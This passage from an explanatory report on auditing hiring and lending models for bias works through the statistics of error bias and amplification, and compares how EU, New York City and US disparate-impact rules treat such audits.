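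The four-fifths benchmark comes from guidelines that US federal agencies issued in 1978 for tests used in hiring. It is not a legal limit. Under the guidelines, a smaller difference can count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers. Galdón-Clavell uses 0.80 as a benchmark for the same reason, and notes that neither EU nor Spanish law has an equivalent figure. The benchmark also does not measure amplification, since a model could widen the gap in its training data and still pass, or narrow a very large one and still fail.

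### Could the increase be due to chance?

The 2,000 applicants are a sample, and other applicants would have produced somewhat different figures. To estimate how different, the auditor can subtract each person's label from the prediction, which gives 1 for a false positive, −1 for a false negative and 0 for everyone else. The average is 0.02 for men and −0.04 for women, and the difference, 0.06, is the error bias.

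The variance of these values within a group is:

variance = (FP + FN) − (FP − FN)²

FP and FN are again shares of the whole group. The variance is 0.08 − 0.02² = 0.0796 for men and 0.08 − 0.04² = 0.0784 for women. The standard error, which measures the typical size of the sampling error, is:

√(0.0796 / 1,000 + 0.0784 / 1,000) = 0.013

A 95% confidence interval for the increase in the gap runs from about 0.035 to 0.085, so the auditor can be confident that the model widens the gap among applicants like these.

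This calculation is paired because it compares the label and the prediction for the same person. A common mistake is to calculate a standard error for each gap, about 0.022 in both cases, and combine them as if the gaps came from different people. That gives a standard error of 0.031 for the difference and an interval from −0.001 to 0.121, so the increase would seem compatible with chance. The paired standard error is much smaller because the label and prediction agree for 92% of the applicants. If the sample contains unusually strong male applicants, both gaps rise, and the effect mostly cancels out of the difference.

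The ratios are less certain than the change in the gap. The usual approximation gives an interval from 0.63 to 0.77 for the model and from 0.73 to 0.88 for the officer. The model's true ratio is very likely below 0.80, but the officer's could easily be above or below that.

With smaller samples, the same error rates would prove much less:

| Men | Women | Standard error | 95% interval for the increase |
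|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.035 to 0.085 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.040 | −0.02 to 0.14 |
| 1,950 | 50 | 0.040 | −0.02 to 0.14 |

An audit of 1,950 men and 50 women is about as uncertain as one of 100 men and 100 women. With these error rates, the auditor needs about 345 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase of 0.06.

The formula fails for very small subgroups. If a model makes no errors on a group of 20 people, the formula gives that group a variance of zero, as if the auditor knew that the model never makes errors on such people. But a model with a true error rate of 14% would still make no errors on 20 people about one time in 20. The auditor should use an exact method for such groups or report that they are too small to judge.

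All these intervals describe one finished model, so they do not measure how the results would vary if the bank trained it again. Wang and Russakovsky trained three types of image network five times each to recognise whether a celebrity looked young or had a big nose. The types ranked the same on accuracy from run to run, but their amplification scores varied so much that the researchers could not tell which type was fairer. A bank must therefore repeat the training if it wants to make a claim about its training method and not just about the model it is using.

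Researchers often leave out this uncertainty. Wang and Russakovsky found that 25 of 48 recent fairness papers from prominent machine-learning conferences reported a fairness measure without error bars. They suggest estimating the uncertainty by bootstrapping, even when training always gives the same model. Bootstrapping means recalculating the result on many random resamples of the test data. In the worked audit, each resample should keep an applicant's label and prediction together.

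### Missing group data

Auditors often do not know who belongs to which group. In Barcelona, 24.0% of the records lacked the candidate's gender and 14.5% lacked a country of origin.

The auditor can calculate how much the applicants whose sex is missing could change the result. Suppose the bank has another 630 applicants whose sex nobody recorded, which is 24% of the new total. The model makes 22 false positives and 28 false negatives among them, about the same error rate as before. The increase in the gap is largest if all the new false positives are men and all the new false negatives are women, and smallest if the reverse is true. Depending on the sexes of these applicants, the increase for all 2,630 people could be from 0.003 to 0.092. The extremes are unlikely, but ruling them out requires an assumption about why the information is missing. For example, if women who expect discrimination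 are more likely to leave the question blank, the recorded women are not typical of all women.

Missing group data can also affect which remedy an audit recommends. Tomar compared five training methods, including ordinary training with no correction, and used a fixed rule to choose between them. Hiding some or all of the group labels from training changed the choice in 37.3% of comparisons. Rerunning the audit with complete labels and a new random seed changed it in 53.8%. Tomar concludes that an audit should report both rates, so that readers do not mistake ordinary instability for an effect of missing data.

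Tomar hid the labels from the training methods but used all of them to measure the results. The experiment therefore shows how missing labels affect the choice of a remedy. It did not test how much they distort the measured gap, so it does not show that auditors can ignore incomplete records.

### When the training data are out of reach

A company that uses a pretrained language model usually cannot inspect the text the model was trained on. Even if it could, the text would rarely contain a label for the company's task, such as whether an applicant deserves an interview.

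The auditor can still measure the prediction gap, which does not depend on labels. The auditor can also collect new labels, perhaps by asking several experienced recruiters to judge 2,000 past applications without seeing names, and then calculate how much of the difference between the model's gap and the recruiters' gap comes from false positives and how much from false negatives. This shows whether the model is more unequal than the recruiters, but not whether it amplified a pattern in its training data.

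The choice of reference can decide the answer. Wang and Russakovsky tested FitBERT, a language model that fills in blanks in sentences, on the connection between occupations and pronouns. No correct answer exists for a sentence such as "The [blank] went on a walk", so they compared the same predictions with several references. These are the scores for the effect of an occupation on the predicted pronoun:

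| Reference | Amplification score |
|---|---|
| "He" and "she" equally common in every occupation | 0.137 |
| How often they occur together in English Wikipedia | 0.037 |
| Men's and women's shares of each occupation in the United States | −0.125 |

FitBERT strongly amplifies the difference relative to equal shares but reduces it relative to the American workforce. Wikipedia was part of the training data for BERT, the model behind FitBERT, so only the middle row comes close to measuring amplification of the training data. Wang and Russakovsky warn against treating the last row as proof of fairness, because the model favoured "he" overall. This increased the bias for some occupations and reduced it for others, and these effects roughly cancelled in the average.

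Sometimes an auditor cannot measure the prediction gap. TalentClue would not disclose how it matched and ranked candidates, and the records did not show whom its searches had left out. Galdón-Clavell could compare outcomes later in the process, but could not determine whether the searches returned a fair selection of eligible candidates. An organisation buying such a system could avoid this problem by requiring the vendor to keep a record of everyone the software considered.

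### Rules about data and rules about outcomes

European and American rules start from opposite sides of the identity, and Article 10 of the EU's AI Act starts with the data. As published in 2024, it requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that are likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures against them. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Under strict conditions, providers may use sensitive information such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, which helps when group data are missing.

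Northern Bank's records could meet all these requirements even if its model widens the gap. The Act also requires risk management, human oversight and monitoring of systems in use, which reduces this risk, but it sets no numerical limit on a gap in decisions.

A 2026 amendment postponed these duties, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as machinery. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, so providers still lack agreed technical guidance on how to examine data for bias.

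Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to commission a yearly independent audit of the outputs of any software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the audit must calculate selection or scoring rates by sex, race and ethnicity, and impact ratios. The employer must publish a summary and tell candidates about the software. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but the law does not set an impact ratio that the software must achieve.

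An audit under this law needs no labels. If the model in the worked audit selected job applicants instead of borrowers, the published ratio would be 0.69. Readers would not learn that the employer's past decisions had a ratio of 0.80, or that the model caused the rest of the difference.

The ratio may also be calculated at a different threshold from the one the employer uses. For software that produces scores, the city's rules compare the shares of each group that score above the median. Suppose there are equal numbers of men and women, their scores follow bell curves of the same width, and men's average is a fifth of a standard deviation higher. About 54% of men and 46% of women score above the median, a ratio of 0.85, so the published audit would pass the four-fifths benchmark. If the employer interviews only the top 5%, it selects 6.0% of men and 4.0% of women, a ratio of 0.66, which fails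 the benchmark.

Auditors have a lot of freedom in other respects. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the law does not settle whether they should examine only the software or the whole decision process, or what access to the software they should have. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) adds that an audit can leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In Barcelona, this would have excluded the non-binary candidates, who had the lowest ratio.

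US disparate-impact law also starts from outcomes, but then requires a justification. In employment cases, the plaintiff must first show that a practice puts a group at a disadvantage. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. Even if the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. Label quality matters when the employer justifies the practice, because a model that accurately predicts a manager's past choices may poorly predict who would do the job well.

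Congress wrote this test into employment law in 1991. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to make enforcing disparate-impact rules a low priority. The order could not repeal the statute, which also allows workers and applicants to sue.

The three rules would direct an auditor to different parts of the worked example:

| Rule | Starting point | Main finding | What it could miss |
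|---|---|---|---|
| Article 10 | Data | Label gap of 0.10 | The further 0.06 from the model's errors |
| Local Law 144 | Software's outputs | Ratio of 0.69 | How much of the gap was already in the labels |
| Disparate-impact law | Effect of the practice | Ratio of 0.69, followed by a dispute about its justification | Gaps that nobody brings to court |

Loans fall outside Local Law 144, and credit has its own US statute, so the table assumes a hiring model with the same figures.

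### What reviews of audits found

New York's compulsory audit law has the longest record, and the results are not encouraging. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports that only 19 audits appeared in the law's first six months. Galdón-Clavell cites a 2024 study by Wright and colleagues in which only 5% of employers had posted an audit, and 96% of those audits reported passing ratios.

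The high pass rate is weak evidence about hiring software in general, because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. An employer with a poor result can conclude that its software does not substantially assist decisions and publish nothing. For the same reason, a missing audit does not prove that an employer broke the law. Pooling different jobs can also produce a pass, as it did in the pymetrics data.

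Official checks have missed many problems. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, reviewed 32 published audits and found one case of non-compliance. The New York State Comptroller reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. The department relied on complaints to find violations, but the city's hotline misdirected 75% of test calls about hiring software, according to DLA Piper's account of the Comptroller's report, published in December 2025. Applicants who never see other applicants' results also have little reason to complain.

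The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and has since become more active. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's briefing from November, describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. It lists algorithmic decisions among the department's priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. Better enforcement should produce more audits and catch more mistakes in them, but it will not add the labels an auditor would need to separate the employer's past decisions from the model's errors.

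A yearly audit can also go out of date. In Barcelona, the difference between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. Galdón-Clavell therefore recommends continuous monitoring, which would also show whether a change in the gap followed a change in the software, the staff or the applicants.

### Is zero amplification a sensible goal?

A model with zero amplification has the same gap as its labels. If those labels record unjust decisions, the model repeats the injustice and still gets a perfect score on amplification.

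Wang and Russakovsky accept this objection to their own measure. They applied it to COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending, and found amplification close to zero at almost every threshold, but the racial difference in false positive rates was large at all realistic thresholds. They add that a person's risk of reoffending can change, so a court that only tries to match past patterns may overlook help that would lower that risk.

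A target of zero amplification would also allow the largest gaps at organisations with the worst records. Suppose one employer's past decisions have a gap of 0.30 and its model has the same gap. Another employer's past decisions have no gap and its model has a gap of 0.05. Only the second employer's model would miss the target, but women applying to the first employer face a gap six times as large.

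An auditor can measure amplification without treating the label gap as acceptable. In the worked audit, 0.10 of the model's gap of 0.16 was already in the officer's decisions and 0.06 came from the model's errors. The bank may need to correct both. Better features or a different threshold might remove the 0.06, but correcting the 0.10 requires investigating how the officer decides. If the audit reported only the total, the bank might improve the model and leave most of the gap in place.

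Wang and Russakovsky also argue that the direction of an error matters. Wrongly labelling a woman as cooking reinforces a stereotype, while the same mistake about a man does not. Comparing accuracy treats the two errors alike, but an amplification score counts them in opposite directions. They consider the amplification score most suitable where the labels are known to be true and matching them is desirable. One of their examples is detecting automated accounts on social media without treating names from certain regions as suspicious.

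They see an advantage in requiring zero amplification rather than equal selection rates, because a perfectly accurate model has zero amplification but cannot have equal selection rates when the label rates differ. This advantage shrinks when the features are weak, because zero amplification can then conflict with accuracy too, as it did for the programming course.

The right target for the error bias depends on what the labels record. If the labels are correct and the difference between the groups is justified, zero is a reasonable target. If the labels come from biased decisions, a good model's predictions should differ from them. The earlier loan model, for example, approved all the women who would repay, including those the officer had refused.
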